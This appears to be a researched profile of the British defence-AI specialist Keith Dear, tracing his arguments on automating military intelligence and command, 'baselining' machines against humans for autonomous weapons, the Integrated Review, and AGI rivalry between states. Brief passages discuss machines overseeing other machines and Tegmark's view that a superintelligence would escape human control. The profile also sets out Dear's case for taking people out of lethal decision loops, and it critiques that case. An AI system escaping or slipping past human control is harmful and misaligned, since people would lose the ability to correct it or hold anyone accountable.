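# Keith Dear on AI, strategic decision-making and the future of command

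## Intelligence work and the 2019 case for machine decisions

Keith Dear is a British specialist in artificial intelligence and defence. He is a former Royal Air Force (RAF) intelligence officer and the founder of Cassi, a company that builds AI for strategy. His central argument is that machines will make better decisions than people in a growing share of military work, including work that senior officers regard as their own.

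Dear spent 18 years as an intelligence officer, according to his MIT Technology Review biography. The profile from Clare Hall, the Cambridge college where he is a fellow, lists service in Iraq, three deployments to Afghanistan, postings to Abkhazia with the United Nations and to Mali alongside the French, and an exchange with the US Air Force as a specialist on the Russian air force. While still serving, he took a doctorate in experimental psychology at Oxford. In his thesis, which King's College London dates to 2018, he asked whether "watching eyes" change how people behave. He then advised the Prime Minister on science, technology, space and the modernisation of defence. That work included the Integrated Review, the government's review of security, defence, development and foreign policy, published in March 2021. At Fujitsu, the Japanese technology company, he launched and led a £22 million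 Centre for Cognitive Technologies. He now runs Cassi and is a group captain in the RAF's reserves.

Several terms recur throughout Dear's writing. Command means both the authority to direct armed forces and the judgement a person uses in doing so. British doctrine gives it to an individual, who answers for the result. Decision support is software that informs or recommends decisions that a person still makes. Writers on military automation describe the person's role by its place in a loop, the cycle of taking in information, deciding and acting. A person is in the loop if the machine must wait for approval of each decision, and out of the loop if it acts without approval. Dear also uses an intermediate term, "on the loop", for a person who watches and steps in only when something goes wrong. That person approves nothing in advance, so in practice the machine is already deciding.

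### Automating the intelligence officer

Dear began with his own profession, intelligence. In October 2018, as a serving wing commander, he published *A Very British AI Revolution in Intelligence is Needed* in War on the Rocks, an American online defence magazine. He urged intelligence officers to help replace themselves with algorithms and wanted the Ministry of Defence to commit to automating 60 per cent of its intelligence collection, processing and analysis by 2025.

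Dear's first reason for automation was the volume of data. The US Air Force recorded some 37 years of video in 2011 alone, more than its analysts could watch, and most of what they did watch held nothing of value. He also cited an estimate that the world would hold 5,200 gigabytes of data per person by 2020, which he equated to 18.5 million books each. Another reason was cost. Britain spent about $52 billion on defence in 2016 and had 152,000 active personnel, while Russia spent $58.9 billion and had more than 831,000. As Dear acknowledged, Russia's lower wages explain a good part of that gap, so he thought automation would help a high-wage country most.

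He also thought the intelligence people produced was poor. In Basra in 2005, he took weeks to realise that reports from different parts of the city referred to two insurgents with the same name. He wrote that software could have quickly told them apart, placed each on a map and supplied a biography. He thought it a scandal that people still counted the holes in bombed runways by eye.

The target was loose. Dear compared it with estimates from the consultancy McKinsey that existing technology could take over 64 per cent of data collection tasks and 69 per cent of data processing. Those figures covered work in general, and intelligence has secrecy rules and computer systems that most offices do not. The target's scope also narrowed over the course of the article. Near the start, the 60 per cent includes analysis, but by the end it covers collection, processing and "current intelligence updates".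 Progress was slow by either definition. In August 2023, on Janes' podcast *Use and limitations of AI in support of OSINT* (open-source intelligence), Dear called the gap between what AI could do for intelligence and what it was doing "vast". He said it was mostly being used to search images.

He spent much of the 2018 article on the resistance he expected. He drew on Richard and Daniel Susskind, whose book *The Future of the Professions* describes audiences of professionals who agree that machines will transform every field except their own. These professionals point to the hardest thing they do, which they say no machine could manage, and overlook the routine work that fills most of their day. Dear expected officers to do the same. He thought algorithms with a far better knowledge of past wars would test even a senior commander's judgement, and that commanders too might end up on the loop.

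The usual evidence for pairing people with machines was "centaur" chess, in which a human player working with a computer went on beating computers for years after unaided humans had stopped winning. Dear replied that this advantage seemed to be disappearing because, as the programs improved, the human partner contributed mainly errors. His reply works well for chess, where every game produces a result and anyone can count the errors, but he gave no comparable count for intelligence analysis or command. Most of his other examples (Go, poker, the early diagnosis of disease) also come from tasks with an answer that somebody can check.

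### Four changes to decision-making

The following year he widened the subject from intelligence staffs to decisions in general. *Artificial Intelligence and Decision-Making* (2019) appeared in the journal of the Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), a London defence think tank, in a special issue on AI that Dear and Ali Hossaini guest-edited. In the abstract, Dear sets out four ways AI will change decisions in defence and security.

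He calls one of them "cognitive manoeuvre", by which he means using predictive analytics to intervene much earlier than was possible before. A military force normally manoeuvres to reach an advantageous position before the enemy does. In cognitive manoeuvre, the side that foresees an event gains its advantage by acting before the other side realises there is anything to decide. His companion article of the same year, *More Science, Less Art*, suggests how such early warning might work. Intelligence services watch for moving tanks, recalled personnel and bursts of radio traffic. Dear pointed to psychological research on "integrative complexity", roughly how black-and-white a leader's language is, which he thought gave a probabilistic indication of whether countries will go to war. He suggested that software tracking leaders' speeches and broadcasts might therefore detect hostile intent before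 any tanks moved. Surprise attacks are rare, however, so even an accurate indicator would raise many false alarms for each real one, and acting early on a false alarm can start the war it was meant to prevent.

The abstract's next claim is that AI will force people to take themselves out of the loop by outperforming them in more and more domains. In this account, commanders stop approving each decision because their approval has started to worsen or delay the results, as the human player's input did in the chess team.

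Dear also expects machines to give advice that is correct but difficult to explain. He expects AI to make human decision-making more rigorous, but only in the short term, because decision-makers will have to spell out the mental models behind their choices before anyone can compare those choices with automated analysis. Advice that nobody can explain is hard to reconcile with reasoning that is open to inspection, so the two predictions are compatible only if the rigour comes first and the opaque advice later.

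### Writing the logic down

Dear's most fully developed argument is the case for rigour, which he made in *More Science, Less Art*, a piece for the RAF's journal, *Air and Space Power Review*. He argued that people must make explicit the logic and steps they follow in a task before they can automate it.

Dear used his own working day as an example. Several hundred intelligence reports arrive on a topic, often already filtered by region or technology. The officer scans the titles for certain words and phrases and, on a good day, gets through 30 to 40 reports that way. He skims those and picks 10 to 20 to read in depth. He reads these for anything that is relevant to his area, fits or breaks a pattern, or might, together with other signs, point to an attack.

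Anyone who tries to automate this must answer questions the officer never had to, such as which words in a title count, how unusual an event must be to break a pattern, what he discards unread, and whether anyone has ever checked if it mattered. Dear argued that the RAF gains from answering them even before the program works, because writing down an officer's assumptions lets colleagues dispute them. He also imagined language models that would search text for "capability, opportunity and intent", the three things intelligence officers look for when they forecast an attack, and produce reports with no human in the analytical loop. This was in 2019, when OpenAI had just held back a language model because its prose was too convincing.

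But the mechanism depends on the kind of software. It works well for an expert system, in which programmers write out a specialist's rules one by one. In machine learning, engineers supply examples and the program finds its own patterns. An officer could hand over ten years of reports, sorted into those he kept and those he dropped, without ever saying why he kept any of them. Dear mentioned both kinds in 2019 and treated them alike. By the time of the Janes podcast he distinguished sharply between them, and cited the computer scientist Richard Sutton's "bitter lesson" that researchers keep trying to encode how experts think, but large amounts of computing power applied to large amounts of data keep producing better results. If Sutton is right, most of the pressure on the officer to explain his methods goes away. He still has to be clear about his aims, because he must tell the system what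 to look for, which Dear called a fundamental challenge.

This is less of a problem for the version in the RUSI abstract, in which commanders must state their reasoning so that someone can compare it with the machine's answer. That applies however engineers built the machine, but it needs an institution that insists on the comparison.

### The kingfisher

Dear wanted commanders to meet the same standard as their staffs and base their plans on falsifiable hypotheses, meaning predictions specific enough that events could prove them wrong. A commander who planned to win over a district by paying for wells and schools, for example, would have to state the expected fall in attacks, the date by which it should happen, and the result that would count as failure.

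In Afghanistan in 2008, Dear saw the intelligence staff of the NATO-led force rely heavily on an opinion survey that reported attitudes across huge regions, in a war driven by local feuds. Commanders could not tell from the survey whether anything they did was working. Dear contrasted this with *Small Wars, Big Data*, a 2018 book by Eli Berman, Joseph Felter and Jacob Shapiro, and in particular with its account of a randomised study across 250 villages. Aid projects there reduced violence only after twelve months of steady work, and only where violence had been moderate to begin with. A commander who simply believed that aid reduces violence would have spent money in the most violent places and learned nothing from the result.

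Many officers would answer that war is an art and that the decisive part of generalship cannot be quantified. T. E. Lawrence put this view best in 1920, when he wrote that nine-tenths of tactics are certain and that officers can learn them from books. He compared the remaining "irrational tenth" to a kingfisher darting over a pool, and thought it was what tested a general. Dear gladly accepted the nine-tenths, since it implies that commanders should be able to support most of a decision with evidence. But he thought Lawrence was wrong to call the remaining tenth irrational. In Dear's view, a general who does the unexpected has reasons he can state, because he has either judged the odds differently from his opponent and from conventional opinion or reasoned one step further along the chain of "she thinks that I will do X, therefore I will do Y".

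His other argument concerns rank. In a strict hierarchy, if the plan is a product of the commander's genius, a subordinate who questions the plan questions the genius. Dear borrowed from cricket here: the staff can no longer play the ball and not the man. Once the commander has written down his premises, a junior officer can attack a premise and leave the general's authority alone. This seems the stronger of the two points, and it needs no AI at all. (Christina Balis and Paul O'Neill, in RUSI's *Trust in AI*, later gave the bird a different use: they likened future command to a murmuration of starlings rather than to a lone kingfisher.)

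The claim that a commander can always state his reasons is weaker, and some of the best evidence against it comes from Dear. On the Janes podcast he described Michael Gazzaniga's experiments with epilepsy patients whose surgeons had cut the connection between the two halves of the brain. Gazzaniga showed a picture to the right half alone, and the patient's hand would point to something that matched it. The left half, which produced the patient's speech, had not seen the picture, so the patient would fluently invent a reason for the choice. Dear used the case to argue that there must be "explainable humans" before anyone demands explainable AI. He added that the most confident forecasters are also the most likely to be believed and to be wrong. But if people invent plausible reasons after the event, ordering them to write their reasons down may produce more invention. It is safer to ask for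 the prediction attached to the plan, because it can be proved wrong however the commander explains it.

Sean Corbett, the podcast's co-host, recalled a commander in the field whom he and Dear had both served as senior intelligence specialists. The commander refused to read their campaign assessments, which agreed with those of the wider intelligence community, because his military judgement told him otherwise. Corbett wondered whether an assessment from an AI would have been better received, but Dear doubted it. Looking back on his article for the RAF journal, Dear said he had failed to understand that the rigour he was recommending "holds up a mirror" that most people do not want to look into. He had written in 2019 as if exposing weak reasoning would improve it, but four years later he counted that exposure among the main reasons organisations put off adopting AI.

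### The quarrel over effects-based operations

Dear worried that readers would take him for a technological determinist, and in the second half of *More Science, Less Art* he reviewed the air forces' history of technological determinism. In the 1990s, better sensors had led some theorists to believe they could know an enemy completely. Richard Szafranski's "neocortical warfare" imagined bombing so well informed that it amounted to a kind of mind control. John Warden pictured the enemy as a body with five rings, which an air force could blind and paralyse. Dear blamed this thinking for "Shock and Awe" and the insurgencies that followed in Iraq and Afghanistan, where the enemy was an adaptive network with no brain to strike. He had made a related argument in 2013 about killing insurgent leaders.

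He was less critical of effects-based operations, a more modest method associated with the American air force officer David Deptula. Planners using it decide what an attack is for, estimate its first, second and third-order consequences, and only then choose what to hit, when and how. Staffs soon began to treat guesses about third-order effects as if they were as precise as the bombs. In 2008 General James Mattis, then head of US Joint Forces Command, banned the term and told his officers to accept that war is uncertain. Another American general, Paul Van Riper, backed him in an article arguing that nothing in the method was worth keeping.

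Dear thought the habit of predicting was worth keeping. He argued that a commander acting under uncertainty must have some expectation of what the action will do, and that effects-based planning at least forced him to state it. After effects-based planning was banned, in Dear's experience, some senior officers stopped predicting outcomes and relied on gut feeling. He thought Ray Dalio's investment firm, Bridgewater, was a better model. Dalio made everyone lay out the assumptions behind each decision. When a prediction failed, the firm corrected the reasoning but kept the method, whereas the armed forces had abandoned the method when their predictions failed.

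Dear proposed expressing forecasts as probabilities and showing the reasoning behind them, which he called a third way between mathematical determinism and "obscurantist reliance on gut feelings". The weak point is his comparison with the investment fund Bridgewater. A fund makes many bets and soon sees the results. A commander fights few campaigns, each different from the last, against opponents who are trying to upset his forecasts, and when a plan fails he can seldom tell which premise was wrong. Dear took part of his case for prediction from a book by the economist Avi Goldfarb and two colleagues, yet Goldfarb and Jon Lindsay, writing for Brookings (2020), expected AI to make the human element in war more important, partly because a clever enemy will change the problem. Even so, having few cases to learn from is not a reason to prefer instinct, because instinct is formed from the same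 few cases, without a record of them.

### A thousand Napoleons

In 2020 Dear took these ideas to a wider audience in an interview with Dominic Nicholls, a defence journalist at the *Telegraph*. Nicholls carries the interview on his site as Addington Word's *Artificial intelligence 'could be worth a thousand Napoleons' to the military*. Dear, speaking in a personal capacity, said Western armies had been trying to build a kind of artificial intelligence out of human beings since the early nineteenth century. In his account, the French relied on the flair of a great commander. The Prussians, who kept losing, decided not to wait for another Frederick the Great and designed a system to turn out "a thousand Napoleons". They divided the headquarters into narrow, specialised functions so that ordinary officers together would produce reliable decisions, which Dear said is "what we're trying to do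 with AI".

The comparison fits Dear's argument in *More Science, Less Art* for method in place of genius. His other example in the interview fits it less well. AlphaGo, DeepMind's program for playing the board game Go, beat one of the world's best players in 2016 with moves that no human had considered, which Dear called "other-worldly". He said that people see only a small number of the possibilities in front of them, and that the program was not limited in that way. But AlphaGo was closer to Napoleon than to the Prussian staff in one respect, because nobody could get an account from it of how it had reached its answer, as a staff officer could from a colleague.

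Dear imagined an AI in a strategic headquarters that, before some future war, recommends a move as strange as AlphaGo's. No one can follow its reasoning, but it has usually been right in wargames. "Do we risk lives?" he asked, but did not answer. By 2023 he had an answer for weapons, where he thought a lower error rate than a soldier's created a duty to delegate. For strategy, the answer depends a good deal on the wargames. Go has fixed rules, both players see the whole board, and a program can play itself millions of times with no doubt about who won, whereas a wargame is somebody's model of a war. When a system that has learned to win in that model recommends a strange move, the move may be brilliant or may exploit a flaw in the model, and an officer who cannot follow the system's reasoning cannot tell which.

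Dear was both hopeful and alarmed about AI. He said it might steady relations between states if it showed each side more of what was really happening. But experiments have shown that people readily make mistakes when someone overloads them with information or frames it in a particular way. Speaking as a psychologist, Dear thought AI would find such vulnerabilities in a headquarters, or in a particular general, faster than human analysts could. He compared the position of psychologists and AI researchers to that of the physicists who built the first nuclear weapons in the Manhattan Project.

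The evidence for manipulation on that scale was weaker than the comparison suggests. A year earlier, writing about the political consultancy Cambridge Analytica, Dear had conceded that nobody could prove its targeted messages had changed the result of any vote. A general advised by a staff is probably harder to manipulate than a voter reading messages on a phone. But the danger also applies to Dear's own remedy. Writing down a commander's premises makes it easier for his staff to correct him, but it also makes him easier to predict if an enemy steals the document.

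## Government, Fujitsu and human control of weapons, 2020–2023

In 2020 Dear worked in Downing Street on the Integrated Review, though accounts of his role differ. His RUSI biography says he was an expert adviser to the Prime Minister on the Review and on modernising defence, and also led on space strategy. His biography for DSEI, a London arms fair, goes further, describing him as "leading in the re-write". At the House of Commons Defence Committee's *One-off Session on the Future of Warfare* (2026), Edward Stringer, a retired air marshal, called him part of "the writing team". But in *The Integrated Review*, the think tank Policy Exchange named the Review's lead author as John Bew, the Prime Minister's foreign affairs adviser, who had once run a project at the think tank. Jack Watling of RUSI wrote in *A Post Mortem of a Disintegrated Review* that a small team in No 10 drafted the core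 of the document. Dear was probably in that team and may have led on part of the text, but none of these accounts credits him with a particular passage.

The Integrated Review predicted that competition between states would matter more than terrorism in the years to 2030. Dear summarised its case in *Ukraine, the Integrated Review & Land Power in Europe* (2022), an article for the British military website Wavell Room. States would compete mainly over economics, through science and technology. The Review described China as the most important competitor and Russia as the most acute threat. Its aim was for Britain to become a "science and tech superpower" by 2030, an emphasis that The Cipher Brief's *Britain's Integrated Review* singled out as striking. In 2023 Dear told a House of Lords committee that a guiding principle in writing the Review had been the belief that automation, robotics and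 AI would completely transform the economy, for better and for worse.

That principle had less influence on what the armed forces bought. The Ministry of Defence set out its equipment plans in a separate document, the Defence Command Paper. According to Watling, the services had largely finished their proposals by July 2020, before the No 10 team gave them any substantive direction. When critics of cuts to the army said in 2022 that Russia's invasion of Ukraine had discredited the Review, Dear replied that the equipment plans were the ministry's, not the Review's.

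He had already proposed a way to bring the ministry's spending into line in *Innovation and the Integrated Review* (2021), also for Wavell Room. He suggested that no equipment programme should take more than five years from contract to delivery, and that the ministry should give up at least 6 per cent of its assets every year and put the money into new technology. At that rate, it would replace everything about every 17 years. He wanted an arbitrary rule so that the army, navy and air force could not argue their way out of it. His evidence was a McKinsey study of 1,600 companies over 15 years, in which the firms that moved money most boldly earned 30 per cent higher returns on average. Unlike a company that sells a division, however, the armed forces must be ready to fight while they wait for replacements. Dear still favoured the 6 per cent rule in 2023, when the Lords committee asked each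 witness for a single recommendation.

By then he was in industry, leading Fujitsu's new technology centre, initially based in the company's Manchester offices. Fujitsu (2022) announced plans to bring Japanese work on AI, quantum computing and digital twins (computer models of real objects or systems) to Britain, and to create more than 200 skilled jobs within a year. Anwen Owen, the head of Fujitsu UK, said the company wanted "to revolutionise how individuals and organisations make decisions", which had been Dear's subject since 2019.

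### Baselining

Dear gave evidence in a personal capacity to the House of Lords AI in Weapon Systems Committee on 20 April 2023. The committee was examining autonomous weapons, which can select and engage targets with little or no human intervention. He appears in the transcript, *Artificial intelligence in weapons systems* (2023), with King's College London strategy professor Kenneth Payne, James Black of the research organisation RAND Europe, and Courtney Bowman of the software company Palantir.

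Dear's main proposal was baselining, in which the armed forces would test people and machines on the same simulated scenarios. They would measure how often each attacked something they should not and how often each missed a real target. If the machine made fewer errors of both kinds, particularly under pressure, Dear said it "would be unethical not to delegate authority" to it. He thought a grieving parent might one day sue the ministry for leaving a decision to a human when a machine would have been much less likely to kill the wrong person. In 2019 he had predicted that people would leave the decision loop as machines outperformed them, and he now argued that they should do so in such cases.

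To illustrate the test with invented figures, suppose sensors detect 1,000 objects: 50 legitimate targets and 950 non-targets. A person wrongly attacks 4 per cent of the non-targets and misses 20 per cent of the targets. In a familiar setting, a machine wrongly attacks 2 per cent of the non-targets and misses 10 per cent of the targets. In an unfamiliar setting, it still misses 10 per cent of the targets but wrongly attacks 6 per cent of the non-targets.

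| Invented example | Non-targets wrongly attacked | Targets missed | Share of attacks that are wrongful |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person, familiar setting | 38 | 10 | 49% |
| Machine, familiar setting | 19 | 5 | 30% |
| Machine, unfamiliar setting | 57 | 5 | 56% |

In the familiar setting, the machine misses fewer targets and makes fewer wrongful attacks than the person, so nobody has to weigh one kind of error against the other. By Dear's test, the commander should delegate. Nearly a third of the machine's attacks are still wrongful, because non-targets outnumber targets by 19 to 1 and even a small error rate among them produces many wrongful attacks. In the unfamiliar setting, the machine makes 57 wrongful attacks. A fair comparison would test the person there too, since people also do worse in places they don't know. But a simulator result holds only for conditions like those in the simulator,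 and an enemy has good reason to create different ones.

The test also compares a person working alone with a machine working alone. If both instead had to agree before an attack, and their errors were unrelated, the familiar setting would produce less than one wrongful attack on average but 14 missed targets. That might suit a war fought among civilians, but it would be a poor way to defend a ship against missiles. Real errors overlap, because one bad image can mislead both and because, as Payne warned the committee, people tend to accept a machine's judgement without enough scrutiny. Still, a person who performs worse than the machine can be a useful check on it. Dear's chess example made this easy to miss, because the human partner in it contributed mainly errors.

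### What error rates leave out

Dear told the committee that the armed forces could test a machine against the principles of humanitarian law, including distinction and proportionality. Distinction means telling fighters from civilians, and testers can count how often a machine does this correctly. Proportionality is harder to test because it forbids an attack if the expected harm to civilians would be excessive compared with the military advantage, and no simulator can provide a definitive answer for what counts as excessive.

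Payne thought the difficulty was more fundamental. Humanitarian law, he said, combines the belief that everybody has a right to life with the belief that commanders must sometimes weigh numbers of deaths. He said people often fudge the conflict between the two, and he saw no straightforward way to code it into a machine. Dear's argument for a duty to delegate depends on comparing numbers of deaths, so it has less force for someone who thinks each victim was owed a judgement by a person who could have decided otherwise.

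Bowman made a similar point about procedure. In the just war tradition, a commander has to reason through whether an attack is discriminate and proportionate, and Bowman thought automation was shifting attention from that reasoning to scores for machine performance. A reckless strike that happened to hit only soldiers would get a perfect score. Bowman had also described software that finds possible targets in satellite images and leaves the decision to people, so the argument suits a company like Palantir, though it does not depend on Palantir's interests.

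Payne's other objection, that machines will do things no soldier does, seems the most damaging to baselining as a general rule. He said a swarm of 10,000 drones has no human equivalent, so there is nobody to put in the simulator. Baselining works best for tasks that people already do, such as identifying a vehicle, and is least useful for weapons that no person could direct one decision at a time.

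Black agreed with Dear that the necessary laws and procedures existed, but doubted that measurement could settle how safe is safe enough. People still argue over whether a driverless car should match the average driver or meet a higher standard, and Black called that a political and cultural choice. Dear accepted that the public would probably react more strongly to a machine's error than to a person's, and said this was a much harder problem than the technical one. Payne also expected the public to demand more of machines, but thought rivalry between states would push standards down.

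### Delegation and blame

When Lord Clement-Jones asked whether the rules for human actors already covered autonomous weapons, Dear said they did. "We do not need new frameworks", he said, only a more rigorous use of the old ones. He compared the process to the audit that follows when a subordinate goes rogue, in which the armed forces ask whether they selected the right person, trained that person properly and missed a warning sign. After a machine's error, they would ask whether the officer who delegated to it had checked its training data and understood the parameters and orders.

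Accountability is difficult to assign when the officer did everything right. Dear said only that "there is then a decision around accountability", without saying who should answer for the deaths. Unlike a well-trained soldier who commits a crime, a machine cannot stand trial, and Payne asked how there could be restorative justice if a machine committed a war crime.

Lord Houghton, a former head of the armed forces, questioned whether "delegation" was the right word. An officer who delegates to a subordinate expects that person to use judgement. With a machine, in Houghton's view, the officer authorises autonomy and keeps the legal responsibility. Payne added that delegation to junior ranks works because they share a culture with their commander, who can anticipate how they will think. Dear disagreed about the role of trust. He said the armed forces mostly train people, set limits and check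 that they keep within them "nine times out of 10", and can do broadly the same with machines. This fairly describes how an air force qualifies a pilot, but a software flaw, unlike one pilot's bad habit, is present in every copy, so a pass mark that is safe for people may be too low for machines.

Dear accepted that officers would have some new questions to ask before delegating. He said they should find out whether engineers had used the available tools, including one from Fujitsu, to detect unrepresentative data, and whether the system could recognise attempts to mislead it. He gave the example of an enemy who places anti-aircraft weapons on hospital roofs because hospitals are always off the target list.

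He also made a point about exports that he described as saying "the quiet part out loud". He said Britain can sell advanced weapons to almost anyone partly because many buyers lack the training to use them well enough to become a threat. A fully autonomous weapon would not depend on the buyer's training, because the skill would be built in.

### Machines guarding machines

The committee's chair, Lord Lisvane, asked whether such weapons would make conflicts escalate faster. Dear answered with an example from finance. Automated trades take place in 0.004 seconds, too fast for a person to catch a mistake, so the industry uses a "speed bump", a brief delay that other machines oversee. He also cited a paper from December 2022 in which the AI company Anthropic used one AI to help train another to behave as intended. He expected armed forces to use machines to oversee other machines in the same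 way, and that this would keep the number of military "flash crashes", in which automated systems react to one another and events run out of control, broadly flat.

Dear himself gave the best reason to doubt this. He quoted an estimate that a one-millisecond delay costs hundreds of millions of dollars a year in advantage lost to a rival with no delay. A regulator can impose the delay on every trader, but nobody can impose it on both sides in a war. Payne described a RAND wargame in which teams of people and machines faced each other and escalated quickly. Neither side knew how much the other had handed over to machines, so each had a reason to strike first. This was only one tabletop exercise, but it exposed the same incentive that Dear had conceded.

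Dear was less worried about terrorists. He called *Slaughterbots*, a short film by the computer scientist Stuart Russell and campaigners, "propagandistic and overblown". It shows swarms of tiny drones hunting down their victims, which is how many people picture autonomous weapons. Defenders could jam the drones' sensors or burn out their circuits, and Dear credited the analyst Paul Scharre with pointing out that chicken wire or a net would probably stop them. That is more reassuring for a military base or a ministry, where somebody can install the net, than for a crowd in the street. Black noted that Islamic State had already turned commercial drones into crude bombs, and that export controls designed for missiles and engines work badly on software.

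### The pause letter and the caged tiger

Lord Fairfax asked about a recent open letter calling for a pause of at least six months in AI development. Dear said the letter was "for the birds", because nobody would or could have acted on it. He also opposed slowing down in Britain alone, because advances in AI build on one another and a country that fell behind would decline quickly relative to the rest. Payne also thought a pause was wholly unrealistic.

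Yet Dear thought the letter's signatories were right to be concerned, although he disagreed with their remedy. For him the main question was whether people would be able to learn from a failure. He used "artificial general intelligence" (AGI) to mean AI that outperforms most or all people in all cognitive domains. If a system approaching that level caused a disaster from which the world could recover, he thought, governments might find the will to act together. He contrasted this with the physicist Max Tegmark's view that a superintelligence, far beyond human ability, would escape human control. Dear borrowed Tegmark's image of a tiger, which is stronger than people but caged because they are smarter. He told the committee that people should most fear "not the bombs but the intelligence".

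Dear offered no remedy for runaway AI. His approach to weapons depends on the armed forces learning from errors by measuring them, auditing them and retraining the system. This doesn't help if the first serious error leaves no chance to learn from it. He argued against slowing down because others would pull ahead. That argument applies just as much if Tegmark is right, but following it would then hurry every country towards the outcome Dear feared.

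### The Lords report and British policy

British forces had little AI to delegate to in 2023. Dear told the committee that a friend had challenged him to name one major AI project that had made a significant difference at scale to how the forces fight, and that he could not. He returned to this complaint at length after 2024.

The committee published its report, *Proceed with Caution*, on 1 December 2023. Its members wanted human control at every stage of a weapon's life, particularly in selecting and attacking targets. That position is hard to reconcile with a duty to delegate to a machine whenever it scores better. They urged the government to seek "public confidence and democratic endorsement", in the words of UK Parliament's *Government warned to proceed with caution*. Army Technology reported that they also wanted to keep AI out of nuclear command, control and communications.

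The Ministry of Defence replied in *The Government Response to the Report by the House of Lords* (2024). It refused to adopt the committee's definition of an autonomous weapon, saying that others would treat any official definition as the starting point for a treaty banning such systems. It agreed with Dear that existing law was enough. It promised "meaningful human control" through "context-appropriate human involvement", and said that people would always be accountable.

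The ministry counts human judgements made when testing a system and setting its limits, as well as when using it, as human involvement. A weapon can therefore count as being under human control even when people are out of the loop and approve no individual attack. The ministry also suggested that a high-speed air defence system might warrant more autonomy than a weapon in a city. The policy leaves room for much of the delegation Dear wants, but it does not require any. It also promises human control without specifying an error rate at which a machine would be good enough to operate without it.

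Since then the pressure to adopt AI has grown. In *Putting Artificial Intelligence (AI) at the heart of UK Defence* (2026), a letter to staff in June, the ministry's leaders called for Britain to adopt AI faster than its adversaries could. They had set up a taskforce, and one of its four priorities is swarms of AI-enabled uncrewed systems, for which Payne had said there was no human equivalent. The last action they listed under "People and Culture" was to develop the ministry's legal and ethical framework for AI.

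That summer Andy Burnham replaced Keir Starmer as Prime Minister and the Defence Secretary changed twice, according to Drone Wars UK's *UK Military Drone and AI Programmes* (2026). *The United Kingdom's Military AI Ambitions Need Guardrails* (Cole and Wilkinson, 2026) says Burnham's ministers "doubled down" on military AI. In October Uma Kumaran, answering for the Foreign Office, said Britain was promoting "safe, legal and ethical" military AI through the United Nations and NATO (UK Parliament, *Armed Conflict*, 2026). She mentioned neither a treaty nor a definition, so the 2024 position appears to stand.

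Campaigners think the safeguards are weak. In *Britain's military AI revolution*, written for the charity Action on Armed Violence, Overton (2026) objected to official secrecy and to the ministry's reliance on private contractors. In November, Overton (2026) criticised the ministry in *Autonomous military targeting* for failing to record civilian harm. That criticism also matters for Dear's proposal, because baselining starts from a count of how often people make mistakes, and a ministry that does not record the civilians its forces harm can get that count only from a simulator.

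## Artificial general intelligence, rival powers and British defence, 2024–2026

Dear's work on AI and rivalry between states began with Russia. In September 2017 Vladimir Putin said that whoever led in AI would "become the ruler of the world". He also said Russia would share any breakthrough, which got less attention, as Axios pointed out in *Russia, AI, and the future of war*. In *Will Russia Rule the World Through AI?* (2019), an article for RUSI's journal, Dear compared Russia's ambition to lead in AI with its start-ups, supercomputers, electronics industry, education, industrial base and business climate. He judged these foundations "weak and weakening". Russia had little commercial software industry, and he did not expect state-controlled research to make up for it.

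He returned to the subject in evidence to the House of Commons Defence Committee on 3 February 2026. He said Putin's claim had been hyperbole at the time but increasingly looked true. He still thought Russia would not lead. Its chances had shrunk faster since the invasion of Ukraine, and it was coming to depend on China for technology. The Moscow Times' *Russia China alliance would build artificial intelligence for dictators* (2024) had likewise concluded that Russia would have to accept being the junior partner. Edward Stringer, the retired air marshal, told the MPs that China supplied about 60 per cent of what kept Russia's war effort and economy going. In Dear's view, the war helps China by keeping the West occupied and making Russia easier to influence.

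The 2019 indicators suit Dear's question of whether Russia could lead in AI, but they are a poorer guide to what it could do with AI developed by others. Dear estimates that China's open models, which anyone can download, are only six to 12 months behind the American ones. A country with a failing electronics industry can therefore still get good software for its drones.

### A theory of winning

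By 2024 Dear was asking how any country could win such a contest. He gave his answer in a keynote at the Farnborough air show that July and wrote it up in *AI in Defence*, a promotional page for Fujitsu, his employer at the time. He argued that a country needs a "theory of winning", a picture of how it would win a future war, so that it can work backwards to the technology it must invent. For most of history, he said, armies did the opposite, acquiring the longbow or the machine gun and then taking years to learn how best to use it. In Ukraine the technology now changes about every six weeks, so he thought anyone who merely followed it would always be late.

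His main example was the air defence of Britain. In the 1930s many in the government and the RAF believed that "the bomber always gets through" and saw little point in fighters. Winston Churchill and the physicist Frederick Lindemann campaigned for a scientific committee on air defence. Its work led to the Dowding System, the network of radar, observers and control rooms that directed British fighters in 1940. Dear also cited Assault Breaker, a concept that the American defence research agency DARPA developed in 1978 to stop the second wave of a Soviet invasion of Europe. The exhibits at Farnborough, by contrast, seemed to him like pieces of a jigsaw whose finished picture nobody knew.

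Both examples are theories that turned out well, but "the bomber always gets through" was another theory about how the next war would go, and it nearly left Britain without enough fighters. The American case is also less clear-cut than Dear made it. He listed the F-16 and the Apache helicopter among the results of Assault Breaker, but both had flown before 1978, so the concept was partly a new use for machines the Americans already had.

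Sir Hew Strachan, a historian of war who gave evidence beside Dear in 2026, told the MPs that a planner's scenario "will almost certainly be wrong in its particulars". He wanted a system that could deliver equipment quickly for whichever war came. Dear also wants speed, but a country with a theory of winning buys equipment to suit that theory, and the more closely the equipment fits, the more the country loses if the theory is wrong.

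The most ambitious idea in the Farnborough talk was "innovation escape velocity". Dear imagined a country that uses AI to improve AI, run experiments, design products and automate the factories that make them. Each advance would speed up the next until no rival could catch up. He cited a Google Scholar search that found no mention of "self-driving labs" in 2018 and 112 by July 2024, and a report from the company Sakana AI that its language models were building better language models. A count of mentions measures interest in the idea, though, and Dear acknowledged that people were still involved in the experiments.

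His description of China in 2026 is hard to reconcile with escape velocity. He told the MPs that Chinese developers were consistently behind but also consistently following. If a lead compounded in the way he described at Farnborough, the gap should be growing. He also explained that China could win if progress levels off, because the Americans will have paid for the advances and China will match them soon afterwards at much lower cost.

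### Weapons as products of intelligence

Dear told the committee that fear of the arrival of artificial general intelligence (AGI) was driving much of the competition between states, including the scramble for energy and rare earth minerals. He argued that weapons, tactics, strategies and economic policies are all products of intelligence, so whoever has the smarter model will have better ones.

In Dear's account, the two leading powers have different strategies. The United States backs its largest companies to build the largest possible models, on the view that the winner may take everything. China, which cannot invest at the same rate, puts most of its money into following quickly and getting AI used across its industry. Dear thought Britain had neither the industry to copy China nor the ambition to copy America. He recommended investing in a range of unusual designs, such as computing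 based on biology, and securing enough energy to run whatever models allies are willing to share.

Weapons also depend on steel, explosives and factory time. Strachan warned that in a major war with China the United States would not have the capacity to supply Britain, because it would need everything it made. Dear made a related complaint about British procurement, saying that Britain had never been short of promising pilot projects, only of ways to get them to the front line. If that is right, a more capable AI model would add to the good ideas that the Ministry of Defence already fails to use.

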